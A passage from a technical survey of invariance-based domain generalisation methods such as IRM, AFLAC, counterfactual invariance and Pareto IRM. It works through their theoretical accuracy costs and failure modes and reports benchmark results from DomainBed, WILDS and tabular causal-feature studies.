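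In Coloured MNIST, requiring a feature to have the same distribution in every domain is too weak. About half the images are red in every domain, so colour meets the requirement even though its correlation with the label reverses in the test domain.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on what equal feature distributions cost. Suppose there are two domains, $E=0$ and $E=1$, and a yes-or-no label. If the features are independent of the domain, the log loss of any classifier that uses them, averaged over the pooled data, is at least

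$$\big|P(Y=1 \mid E=0) - P(Y=1 \mid E=1)\big| \cdot H(E)$$

The first factor is the difference in how common the label is between domains. $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about which domain an example comes from, and it reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when the domains are the same size. The theorem assumes that the whole input determines both the label and the domain, so any loss must come from the features. If the labels are noisy, the unavoidable error adds to this loss.

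The pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai (34.2%) and the NIH (1.2%) illustrate where the bound comes from. Suppose that X-rays always revealed the diagnosis. Features with the same distribution at both hospitals could at best identify 1.2% of each hospital's patients as ill and 65.8% as healthy. The remaining 33% at each hospital would have the same features, but those at Mount Sinai would be ill and those at the NIH healthy. Their diagnosis would depend entirely on the hospital, which the features must not reveal. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the loss is $0.33 \times 0.69$, or about 0.23 nats. The uncertainty before seeing an X-ray is 0.47 nats, so the restriction would remove about half the information in a perfect image.

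IRM would lose nothing in this idealised case. If the image determines the diagnosis, the probability of pneumonia given the whole image is the same at both hospitals, so IRM can keep the whole image. The bound applies only to the average loss in the training domains, so it does not show that such features would do worse at a third hospital.

For numerical labels and squared error, the corresponding bound is $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and the domain. This bound can be far below the error that invariance actually adds. In the three-variable example, $Y$ averages zero in every domain, so the bound is zero, yet requiring equal feature distributions across domains leaves a linear predictor no features it can use to predict $Y$.

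### Invariance limited by accuracy

Developers can also settle for partial invariance. Zhao and colleagues show that features which keep all the information about the label must also keep at least as much information about the domain as the label itself provides. In the pooled X-rays, a patient with pneumonia probably came from Mount Sinai, so any feature that identifies pneumonia also carries information about the hospital.

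Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, had already found the same limit and built a training method around it. They start from adversarial training, in which one network (the discriminator) tries to guess the domain from the features while another (the encoder) learns to produce features that defeat it. They prove that the encoder cannot achieve both perfect invariance and the best possible accuracy if

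$$I(Y;E) > H(Y \mid X)$$

that is, if the label reveals more about the domain than the uncertainty about the label that remains given the full input.

Adversarial feature learning with accuracy constraint (AFLAC) trains the encoder until the discriminator's predicted distribution over domains matches $P(E \mid Y)$, the mix of domains among examples with the same label. One of the datasets used with AFLAC, WISDM, records the movements of 36 people, each treated as a domain. Some of them avoided jogging because they were unfit. The features of a jogging example are then allowed to show that the person is probably one of the fitter ones, but nothing more about who it is.

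Akuzawa and colleagues also trained a version of AFLAC with the overall mix of domains, $P(E)$, as its target, and so full invariance as its goal, to isolate the effect of this change. They tested every method on domains left out of its training data. The datasets were rotated digits, some of which were rarer at some angles, pictures in four artistic styles (PACS), movement data (WISDM) and emotional speech by ten actors (IEMOCAP).

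| Average accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | Standard adversarial training | AFLAC aiming for full invariance | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, version 1 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Rotated digits, version 2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Rotated digits, version 3 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| PACS | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| WISDM | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

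AFLAC has the highest average in every row, but on the real datasets the margins are small. The digits give the clearest support for the theory. With upright digits as the test domain in version 1, AFLAC beat its fully invariant copy by 3.2 points on the digits whose frequency varied between angles and by 1.6 on those whose frequency did not. (These scores combine precision and recall.)

In the speech results, AFLAC's higher average than the fully invariant copy depends on one actor. For that actor, the ordinary network scored 76.6%, standard adversarial training 47.2%, the fully invariant copy 64.7% and AFLAC 74.3%. Without that actor, the copy would be slightly ahead of AFLAC, by 63.2% to 62.9%.

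Akuzawa and colleagues also found that the fully invariant methods sometimes beat AFLAC at a well-chosen penalty weight. They suggest that giving up accuracy in the training domains can occasionally help in a new one. That weight is hard to find without target data, though, and AFLAC was less sensitive to the choice of weight.

### Counterfactual invariance

Another kind of invariance concerns single examples. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a variable $Z$ that ought not to affect a prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers will find it helpful. Let $X(z)$ be the text that the reviewer would have written if the sentiment had been $z$ and everything else the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

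$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. Nobody observes both versions of a review, so developers cannot check this directly. They can only enforce statistical conditions that follow from it, and these depend on what causes what.

If the text causes the label, as when readers judge a review by reading it, and a confounder links the label to the sentiment $Z$, the predictions must be independent of $Z$. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. In one test on real reviews where the label causes the text, a penalty meant for the first case made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

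Counterfactual invariance can exclude features that are useful in every domain. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. The detail depends partly on sentiment, so a predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment cannot use the part that does.

Veitch and colleagues prove the general point with a small example in which $Y$ and $Z$ are each 0 or 1 and the input $X$ is 1 only when both are 1. Changing $Z$ can change $X$, so a counterfactually invariant predictor cannot use $X$ at all and must always give the base rate of $Y$. But $X=1$ guarantees that $Y=1$, so a predictor that predicts $Y=1$ with certainty when $X=1$ and gives the base rate otherwise is never worse, and it is better in every domain where $X=1$ occurs. Invariance therefore reduces accuracy here without protecting against domain shift. If $Y$ and $Z$ are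 independent fair coins, the log loss is 0.69 for the invariant predictor and 0.52 for the other.

In other cases, invariance does protect against domain shift. Veitch and colleagues trained language models to predict helpfulness from Amazon reviews in which helpful reviews were positive less often than chance would predict. An ordinary model did worse than guessing on reviews where the two usually went together. Models trained with the appropriate penalty held up much better under such changes, but were somewhat less accurate on reviews like those in training.

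### Hidden confounders

So far the stable relation has been there to find. A hidden confounder can remove it, so that even the true cause of the label does not predict it in the same way everywhere. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Generalization and Invariances in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, an earlier version of *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, demonstrate this with a simulation. A hidden variable $H$ affects both $X_2$ and the label:

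$$X_2 \leftarrow -H + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_2 + 3H + \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad X_1 \leftarrow Y + X_2 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

$H$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two training domains have $\sigma^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=2$. Raising $X_2$ by one raises $Y$ by one, so the causal rule gives $X_1$ a weight of 0 and $X_2$ a weight of 1. But a high $X_2$ tends to come with a low $H$, which lowers $Y$, so regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone gives a coefficient of −0.5 in one domain and 0 in the other. IRM's condition rules out the causal rule because in each domain some other classifier fits better.

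Bellot and van der Schaar trained a one-layer network on data with a hidden confounder and obtained weights of (0.91, −1.02) with ERM and (0.75, −0.76) with IRM. IRM came a little closer to the causal rule, (0, 1), but was still far from it. Simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues also found that IRM did better than ERM with hidden confounders. In a companion simulation without hidden confounding, Bellot and van der Schaar obtained (0.01, 0.98) with IRM. They propose instead requiring the gradients of the error to be equal across domains, but not necessarily zero. With this condition, they recovered (0.01, 0.95) despite the confounder.

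Whether anyone should want the causal rule is another matter. The equations give the mean squared error of each rule in the domain with $\sigma^2=1$, and show how it changes when the mean of one source of variation rises by one:

| Rule | No shift | Shift in the noise of $X_1$ | Shift in the noise of $X_2$ | Shift in $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (0, 1) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| ERM (0.91, −1.02) | 0.88 | 1.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
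| IRM (0.75, −0.76) | 0.93 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

The causal rule ignores all the information about $H$ in the inputs, so its error is more than ten times as large as ERM's. However, its error does not change when the noise of $X_1$ or $X_2$ shifts. This stability is useful only for large shifts, because the noise of $X_1$ would have to shift by more than 3.3 before ERM's error exceeded 10.

The causal rule does not protect against a shift in the hidden variable $H$, and here it is the least robust of the three. ERM's weights happen to cancel almost all of $H$'s effect. Bellot and van der Schaar report the same pattern in their plots, where hidden confounding hurt causal solutions most when the shift did not come from the observed variables. Confounded information can therefore make a predictor more robust as well as more accurate, if the confounder is what changes.

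### What the loss buys

Arjovsky and colleagues want low worst-case risk, so they accept extra error in familiar domains to protect against domains in which the unstable features are misleading. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which domains are possible.

In the three-variable example, the rule using $X_1$ alone is the safest because $X_2$ can be arbitrarily extreme in some possible domains. Suppose instead that only the noise variance can change, anywhere between 0 and 20. The rule ERM learns from the two training domains then has an error of at most 0.96, while the $X_1$ rule's error rises to 20, even though its coefficient is correct at every noise level. The $X_1$ rule does better only when the variance is below about 0.88. In this narrower set of domains, ERM has both the lower worst-case risk and the lower average risk.

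Coloured MNIST has a similar threshold, which depends on the measure of error. If colour disagrees with the label at most 25% of the time in every domain, following colour is always at least as accurate as following shape. If colour disagrees more often than that in any possible domain, no rule has a better worst-case accuracy than shape alone. For log loss, the threshold is 50%. For example, if colour disagrees at most 40% of the time, a model that treats it as 60% reliable has a lower log loss than the shape-only model in every domain. A feature whose strength varies but whose direction never changes is therefore worth using cautiously, but exact invariance discards it.

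Veitch and colleagues give conditions under which the best counterfactually invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk. Each label must be equally common in all domains, and the features affected by $Z$ must add no information about the label beyond what $Z$ and the remaining features provide. More than one label must be possible for every value of $Z$. Conditions on the causal structure also limit how confounding can act when the text causes the label. Under these conditions, any predictor that gains from the link between $Z$ and the label in one domain will lose in another where the link is reversed. The example in which $X=1$ guarantees $Y=1$ violates these conditions, because $X$ remains informative about $Y$ even when $Z$ is known.

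In experiments by Bellot and van der Schaar on medical data, giving up training accuracy for invariance was worthwhile in one case and mostly not in another. The first case combined chest X-rays from the NIH and a hospital in Guangzhou. The NIH supplied 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the two training domains, but 10% in the test domain. ERM scored 91.6% in training and 52.7% in the test, where guessing gives 50%. IRM scored 89.3% and 58.6%, and their own method 84.4% and 63.1%. Compared with ERM, both methods gained more accuracy in the test than they lost in training, but this test reverses the link between hospital and disease by design, as Coloured MNIST reverses the link between colour and label.

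Another experiment compared IRM with ERM at predicting the survival of heart-failure patients across five medical studies, leaving out age so that it became a hidden confounder. The differences between the studies were real, not artificially introduced. IRM's training accuracy was 1.5 points lower than ERM's (91.7% against 93.2%), and its accuracy on the held-out studies was 0.2 points higher (75.6% against 75.4%), a difference well within the variation between runs.

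## Why the trained objective loses more accuracy than the principle requires

A perfectly invariant predictor loses only the information in unstable features. A network trained with IRM can lose more, because there may be too few training domains, the practical penalty only approximates the principle, and the optimiser may stop at a poor solution. Some of these problems leave the network relying on unstable features, which reduces accuracy in new domains, while others also weaken the stable features, which reduces accuracy in every domain.

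### Too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study IRM with unlimited data from each training domain, so sampling error plays no part. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and shifts the averages of two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The stable features $z_c$ behave the same way in every domain, while the mean and variance of the unstable features $z_e$ depend on the domain $e$. The input combines both groups of features without losing information about either.

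For linear mixtures and linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, IRM's exact solution is the best stable predictor if and only if there are more training domains than unstable features. With 50 stable and 50 unstable features, IRM therefore needs at least 51 domains. The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires 53 in this case, but it does not establish whether fewer would be enough.

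With too few domains, IRM can combine several unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose there are two training domains. In the first, one unstable feature averages 1 or −1, with the same sign as the label, and another is pure noise. In the second, the two features swap roles. Their sum has the same relation to the label in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. The table gives the accuracies when there is also one stable feature that averages 0.5 or −0.5, all the noise has a variance of 1, and the labels are equally common. In the new domain, both unstable features average 1 or −1, with the opposite sign to the label.

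| Features used | Training domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 69% | 69% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 76% | 8% |
| Stable feature and the sum | 81% | 19% |

IRM chooses the last predictor because it has the lowest training error of those that satisfy its constraint. A third training domain in which both unstable features followed the label would prevent this, because a given sum would be stronger evidence about the label there than in the other two domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only unstable features can have lower training error than the best stable one, as in the second row. This is more likely when there are far fewer domains than unstable features.

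Nonlinear networks raise a further problem, which Rosenfeld and colleagues demonstrate by constructing a predictor by hand. In the space of unstable features, the training examples form a cloud for each label in each domain. They draw a ball around each cloud that contains nearly all its points. Their predictor uses only the stable features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all the features, as ERM would. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, they can choose balls that leave out at most about four training examples in a million, so IRMv1's penalty is close to zero.

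If a new domain's clouds are far enough from the training clouds, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough, about 97% of the predictor's predictions in that domain can be wrong. The same argument applies to V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, and the lower training error outside the balls even counts in its favour. The proof does not show that ordinary training would find one. The researchers add that training domains covering nearly every possibility would solve the problem, but that ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

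### What IRMv1 overlooks

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the error in a domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model trained with IRMv1 can do worse in new domains than one trained with ERM. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the 2021 paper's example with two binary clues, which can stand for shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training domains, while colour disagrees 11% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

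Code the label $Y$, the shape $x_1$ and the colour $x_2$ as 1 or −1, and let the prediction be $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, judged by squared error. IRMv1's penalty is zero in domain $e$ when $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$, which works out as

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1.6\,b_e\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2$$

Here $b_e = 1-2p_e$, and $p_e$ is the probability that colour disagrees with the label. If $w_1 = 0.625$, the two terms containing $b_e$ cancel, so the equation no longer depends on how reliable colour is. Setting $w_2$ to about 0.331 then satisfies the equation in every possible domain, so adding more domains would not rule out this solution.

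The table compares this predictor with the ones that ERM and the full IRM principle would give. The last column is for a new domain where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Average training error | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| IRMv1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

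IRMv1 selects its predictor over the invariant one because both have zero penalty and the selected predictor has the lower training error. This predictor relies on colour more than ERM does. The full principle would reject it because, when shape and colour disagree, shape is right 53% of the time in one training domain and 86% in the other, so the best prediction differs between them. The IRMv1 penalty doesn't detect this difference because it only tests whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would reduce the error in each domain.

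Measuring accuracy would not reveal it either. All three predictors give more weight to shape than to colour, so they all classify 90% of examples correctly in every domain and differ only in how confident they are.

Adding the V-REx penalty on unequal errors solves this example, because IRMv1's choice has errors of 0.24 and 0.43 in the two training domains, whereas the invariant predictor has 0.36 in both. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined penalties recover the invariant predictors for all problems of this two-clue type.

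*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a different condition, called MRI, which requires the average prediction for each label to be the same in every domain. The average colour for a given label changes between domains, so in this example the condition forces the weight on colour to be zero. However, MRI assumes that the labels and the stable features have the same distribution in every domain. Mount Sinai and the NIH would violate that assumption because their rates of pneumonia are very different.

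### Conflict between the error and the penalty

Even a good penalty may be hard to minimise. Chen and colleagues report that the gradients of the error and the penalty often conflict, so a training step that reduces one can increase the other. They observed this for several invariance methods and at different penalty weights. The network keeps its unstable features if the weight is too small, and may fail to learn useful ones if it is too large. Developers often train without the penalty at first, but they then have to tune the length of that period as well as the weight.

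Some compromises between accuracy and invariance cannot be reached with any fixed penalty weight. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. Suppose three predictors have errors of 0, 6 and 10 and penalties of 10, 6 and 0. All three are Pareto optimal. Minimising error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty selects the middle one only if $\lambda$ is both above 1.5 (to beat the first) and below 0.67 (to beat the last), so no value of $\lambda$ selects it.

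Pareto IRM, Chen and colleagues' method, therefore treats the error, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as separate objectives and adjusts their weights during training. Adding the V-REx penalty matters as much as adjusting the weights, because in the two-clue example the predictor that IRMv1 chooses has the same zero IRMv1 penalty as the invariant predictor and a lower error. With only those two objectives, the invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal. Chen and colleagues report high performance on six datasets with real-world shifts. They also use the trade-off between objectives to choose among trained models, which improved the performance of the selected models by up to 10% across three other datasets.

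The choice of optimisation method alone can make a large difference. Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent on IRMv1 from several starting points in a linear problem with one stable and one unstable feature. Most runs did not end at the invariant predictor. Four predictors satisfied the constraint exactly in that problem, including one that always outputs zero.

They then trained networks on Coloured MNIST in two ways. The usual *penalty method* adds the squared violation of the constraint to the error. It enforces the constraint exactly only as the penalty weight approaches infinity, and very large weights make training unstable. The *augmented Lagrangian* method adds a second term whose weight grows while the constraint is violated, so a moderate penalty weight is enough.

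| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test log loss | Test accuracy, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85% | 10% | 1.44 | 80% |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 73% | 23% | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 64% | 66% | 0.69 | 91% |
| ERM, with colour made uninformative | 74% | 74% | 0.58 | 94% |

The first three columns of results are for the original dataset. The second version has less label noise, and colour matches the label perfectly in one of its training domains. On both versions, the augmented Lagrangian gave much higher test accuracy with the same IRMv1 constraint.

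The log loss results are less favourable. Both IRMv1 models scored 0.69 on the original test set, the same as a model that always predicts 50%. Huh and Baidya found that training with the penalty method often pushed the outputs to zero, which means predicting 50% for everything. Accuracy then depends on tiny deviations from 50%, and in this case most of them still followed colour. The augmented Lagrangian corrected the direction of the predictions, but their probabilities were no better overall.

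The 23% is also an average over runs with a standard deviation of 16 points. Arjovsky and colleagues had reached 66.9% on the original dataset using the penalty method, so the method can work with suitable settings, but a developer without target labels cannot easily identify those settings.

### Learning from finite samples

The failures so far can occur with unlimited data. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) study limited data in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* and find that the number of examples each method needs depends on the kind of shift between the domains.

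In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the average label given the whole input does not. ERM and IRM then approach the same correct predictor as data accumulate. For a set of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if it has more than

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ is an upper limit on the loss. The corresponding formula for IRM has a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, that adds about 4%. IRM must also meet a second minimum, which depends on how strictly it enforces invariance, but this matters less as the set of candidates grows. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, so they can't show that one method always needs less data than the other. They do suggest that IRM has little to lose or gain under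 covariate shift.

ERM and IRM learn different predictors when an unstable feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. ERM then relies on that feature however much data it has. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear and polynomial relations with enough sufficiently different domains, IRM approaches the stable predictor. Its remaining distance from that predictor is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of penalty tolerated, and the data required grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the bound on the distance therefore requires about 16 times as many examples.

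The amount of data required also depends on the number of input dimensions. In the linear case, it grows roughly with the square of that number, so doubling the dimensions takes about four times as many examples. For relations that involve squares and products of features, doubling the dimensions takes about 16 times as many examples, and the number of domains must also grow with the square of the number of dimensions.

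Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Coloured MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. For the covariate-shift version, they removed the label noise and made colour correlate with the label solely by how they selected images. ERM and IRM had similar test errors on this version. On the other three, IRM had lower test error, and more data did not bring ERM's error down to IRM's level.

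IRM's weakest result was on the version with a hidden confounder. Random noise flipped some of the labels and also influenced the colour, so colour indicated which labels were wrong. The confounder did not affect the digit's shape, so a stable relation was still available, unlike in the simulation by Bellot and van der Schaar. Even so, IRM's test error was 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounded features may take more data to eliminate than features caused by the label.

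Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling. In a finite sample, even a stable feature's relation to the label appears to differ slightly between domains. A strict constraint can therefore penalise the feature it is supposed to keep, while a loose one allows unstable features.

### Calibration and the cost of a strong penalty

A network that had learned an invariant predictor would be well calibrated in every domain. Yoshida and Naganuma used calibration to test ERM and five IRM variants on rotated digits, the PACS pictures and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training each model once it reached a set accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

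Judging by their calibration in the test domains, most of the IRM variants showed little sign of having learned a more invariant predictor than ERM. ERM had an average calibration error of 9.9 percentage points and an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 9.7 points and 79.1% for IRMv1. Three of the other variants had calibration errors between 9.5 and 10.4. The exception was IB-IRM, which also penalises the variance of the features so that the network keeps less information about the input. It had a calibration error of 7.4 and an accuracy of 78.8%. Its calibration error was much lower than ERM's on the digits (1.6 against 5.3) and VLCS (7.8 against 12.5), but slightly higher on PACS (12.9 against 12.0).

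Strengthening IRMv1's penalty on the rotated digits reduced the calibration error, as it had on Coloured MNIST, but it also drastically lowered accuracy.

A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy in other invariance methods. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested CORAL, which matches summary statistics of the features across domains. They used coloured, rotated digits and increased the number of training domains while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The table gives target-domain accuracy at the number of domains where it was highest and at the largest number tested.

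| Penalty weight | Best number of domains | Largest number of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 68.8% |
| 100 | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| 250 | 68.8% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Accuracy rose at first as domains were added, then fell, and it fell more steeply with a larger penalty. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by proving that each added domain imposes further constraints on the features. If the features must satisfy all of them exactly, adding a domain cannot increase the information they carry about the label. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' result, by contrast, extra domains help by ruling out unstable features. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the constraints, because each domain also had fewer examples as the number of domains grew.

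On PACS, Nguyen and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture. The one trained without alignment scored 89.1%. Requiring the features of each class to have the same distribution in all training domains lowered this to 87.1%. Aligning only the domains and classes that the network had learned to group together gave 89.0%, so selective alignment avoided the loss but did not improve on ordinary training. The score rose to 90.9% only when they also encouraged the network to form clear and balanced groups.

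### When a penalty removes a feature

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, adapt Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics to explain what happens to each feature as the penalty grows. One such transition is a magnet losing its magnetism at a certain temperature. In their simplest model, a feature's coefficient is the product of two trained weights. The model also includes weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls all weights towards zero.

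Some invariance penalties act on the square of a single weight when the weights are small. With a penalty of this kind, the size of the coefficient after training is

$$|\beta| = \frac{1}{m}\max\left(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{k(k+\lambda\gamma)}\right)$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ measures how much it varies between domains, $k$ is the strength of weight decay, and $m$ measures how sharply the error rises when the coefficient is wrong. The coefficient becomes exactly zero when the penalty weight $\lambda$ reaches $(a^2/k-k)/\gamma$.

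Suppose $k=0.1$ and $m=1$. The stable feature in the table has $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$. The unstable feature predicts better in training but varies more, with $a=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$.

| Penalty weight | Stable coefficient | Unstable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 6.3 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 |

When its weight is between 6.3 and 24, the penalty removes the unstable feature and keeps the stable one. Wang and colleagues call this range the selective-retention window. But the stable coefficient has already fallen by over 40% at the start of the window, so the model loses some useful information even at the best weight. If the stable feature predicted the label less well, with $a=0.2$, it would disappear at a weight of 3, before the unstable one, and no weight would remove only the unstable feature.

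Other penalties depend on the square of the whole coefficient, and therefore on the fourth power of the weights. They shrink a feature but never remove it. At a penalty weight of 24, the unstable coefficient in this example would still be about 0.03. By this analysis, the full version of CORAL can remove features at a finite penalty weight, while a version that matches only covariances can only shrink them. Two methods with the same aim can therefore respond very differently to the same increase in penalty weight.

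Experiments with small models, including one based on MNIST, matched these predictions. Some used penalties built from known values of each feature's sensitivity to the domain. Developers do not normally know these values, and Wang and colleagues point out that associations in a finite number of training domains cannot determine them uniquely without further assumptions about the data.

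## Benchmark results without target labels

Without target labels, researchers compare IRM with ERM by training both on several domains and testing them on data that differ from those domains. IRM usually performs roughly as well as ERM or slightly worse. Its largest gains are in worst-group accuracy when each training example is marked with its group, but many such tests show little gain.

### DomainBed

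Early papers on domain generalisation used different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning, so their scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, built a common test called DomainBed and described it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). It contains seven image datasets:

- Coloured MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits
- PACS, with its four artistic styles, and VLCS, with its four photograph collections
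- Office-Home, which shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs
- Terra Incognita, which has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations
- DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object in six styles

Each domain in turn is the target, and the models train on the others. Most networks start from ImageNet weights, so training them on the other domains is source fine-tuning. Every method gets the same number of random draws of its settings, such as the learning rate and penalty weight.

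DomainBed offers three rules for choosing one of the trained models. *Training-domain validation* holds back part of each training domain and picks the model that is most accurate on those parts. This favours models that suit the training domains, whether or not they suit the target. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. It is closer to the real task, but each model learns from fewer domains. *Test-domain validation* picks the model using labelled target data. Developers without target labels cannot use this rule, but it shows how well a method could do if they guessed the right settings.

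ERM had a higher average than IRM under all three rules. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 66.6% and IRM 65.4%, and none of the other methods beat ERM by more than a point. ERM's lead over IRM came almost entirely from DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9% and IRM 33.9%. Without that dataset, ERM would average 70.9% and IRM 70.6%. IRM's DomainNet score also varied much more between repetitions, with a standard error of 2.8 points compared with 0.1 for ERM.

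The choice of model-selection rule mattered most on Coloured MNIST. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 52.0% and ERM 51.5%, averaged over the three possible target domains. Selecting models with target labels raised these scores to 67.7% and 57.8%. Some of the IRM models had therefore learned to rely less on colour, but training-domain validation did not select them because colour predicts the label well in the training domains.

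ERM in DomainBed differs slightly from ordinary training on pooled data because each training step uses the same number of examples from every domain. This prevents large domains from dominating small ones.

### WILDS

Many of the shifts in DomainBed are changes of artistic style, which few deployed systems face. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built *WILDS* from shifts found in practical applications. For two of its tasks, they chose models by performance on a validation domain that was neither a training domain nor the target.

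The hospital task, Camelyon17, is to recognise tumours in small images of tissue. The models trained on data from three hospitals, with a fourth used for validation and a fifth for testing. ERM's accuracy at the test hospital was 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, and IRM's was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.1. Both are far below the 93.2% that ERM scored on new images from the training hospitals. The difference between the two methods is smaller than either standard deviation.

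The wildlife task, iWildCam, is to name the species in photographs from cameras that contributed no training data. The score combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. ERM scored 31.0 (standard deviation 1.3) and IRM scored 15.1 (standard deviation 4.9), so IRM did clearly worse.

The results for text were mixed. In CivilComments, models detect toxic comments, and the main score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, with groups defined by whether a comment is toxic and which demographic identity it mentions. IRM raised this score from 56.0% to 66.3% while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.8%, a trade-off many platforms would accept. However, the test comments came from the same source as the training comments, so the gain does not show that IRM handles a new website better. In another WILDS task, models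 predict star ratings from Amazon reviews by people absent from the training data. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy, ERM scored 53.8% and IRM 52.4%.

### Causal features on tabular data

If causes have a stable relation to the label, a predictor that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Every dataset had several domains, so they could train a model on some and test it on another.

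For each task, they sorted the features by hand, using existing knowledge of the subject. One set contained only features that clearly influence the outcome, and a larger set added features that arguably influence it. They compared models trained on these sets with models trained on all the features, including consequences of the outcome and features that are only correlated with it.

Nastl and Hardt found that the models with all the features were more accurate than the causal ones on every task, both in the training domains and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in moving to the new domain, so discarding the other features reduced accuracy without making it more stable. The result held when they allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

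Of the algorithms that search for causes automatically, some failed to run, and the others chose variables that did no better than the hand-picked ones. Causal methods designed for domain generalisation did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

This is strong evidence against discarding non-causal features as a general policy for tabular data. For example, a patient's medication is a consequence of a diagnosis but can be one of its best predictors, and doctors in different regions often prescribe similar drugs. The evidence against IRM is weaker, because IRM does not require knowledge of what causes what and can keep a consequence of the label if its relation to the label is the same in every training domain. The 16 tasks also cover only the shifts that happened to occur between their domains. If an important relation reverses, as in Coloured MNIST, a model that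 uses all the features can still fail badly.

### A large gain on faces, but not on incomes or houses

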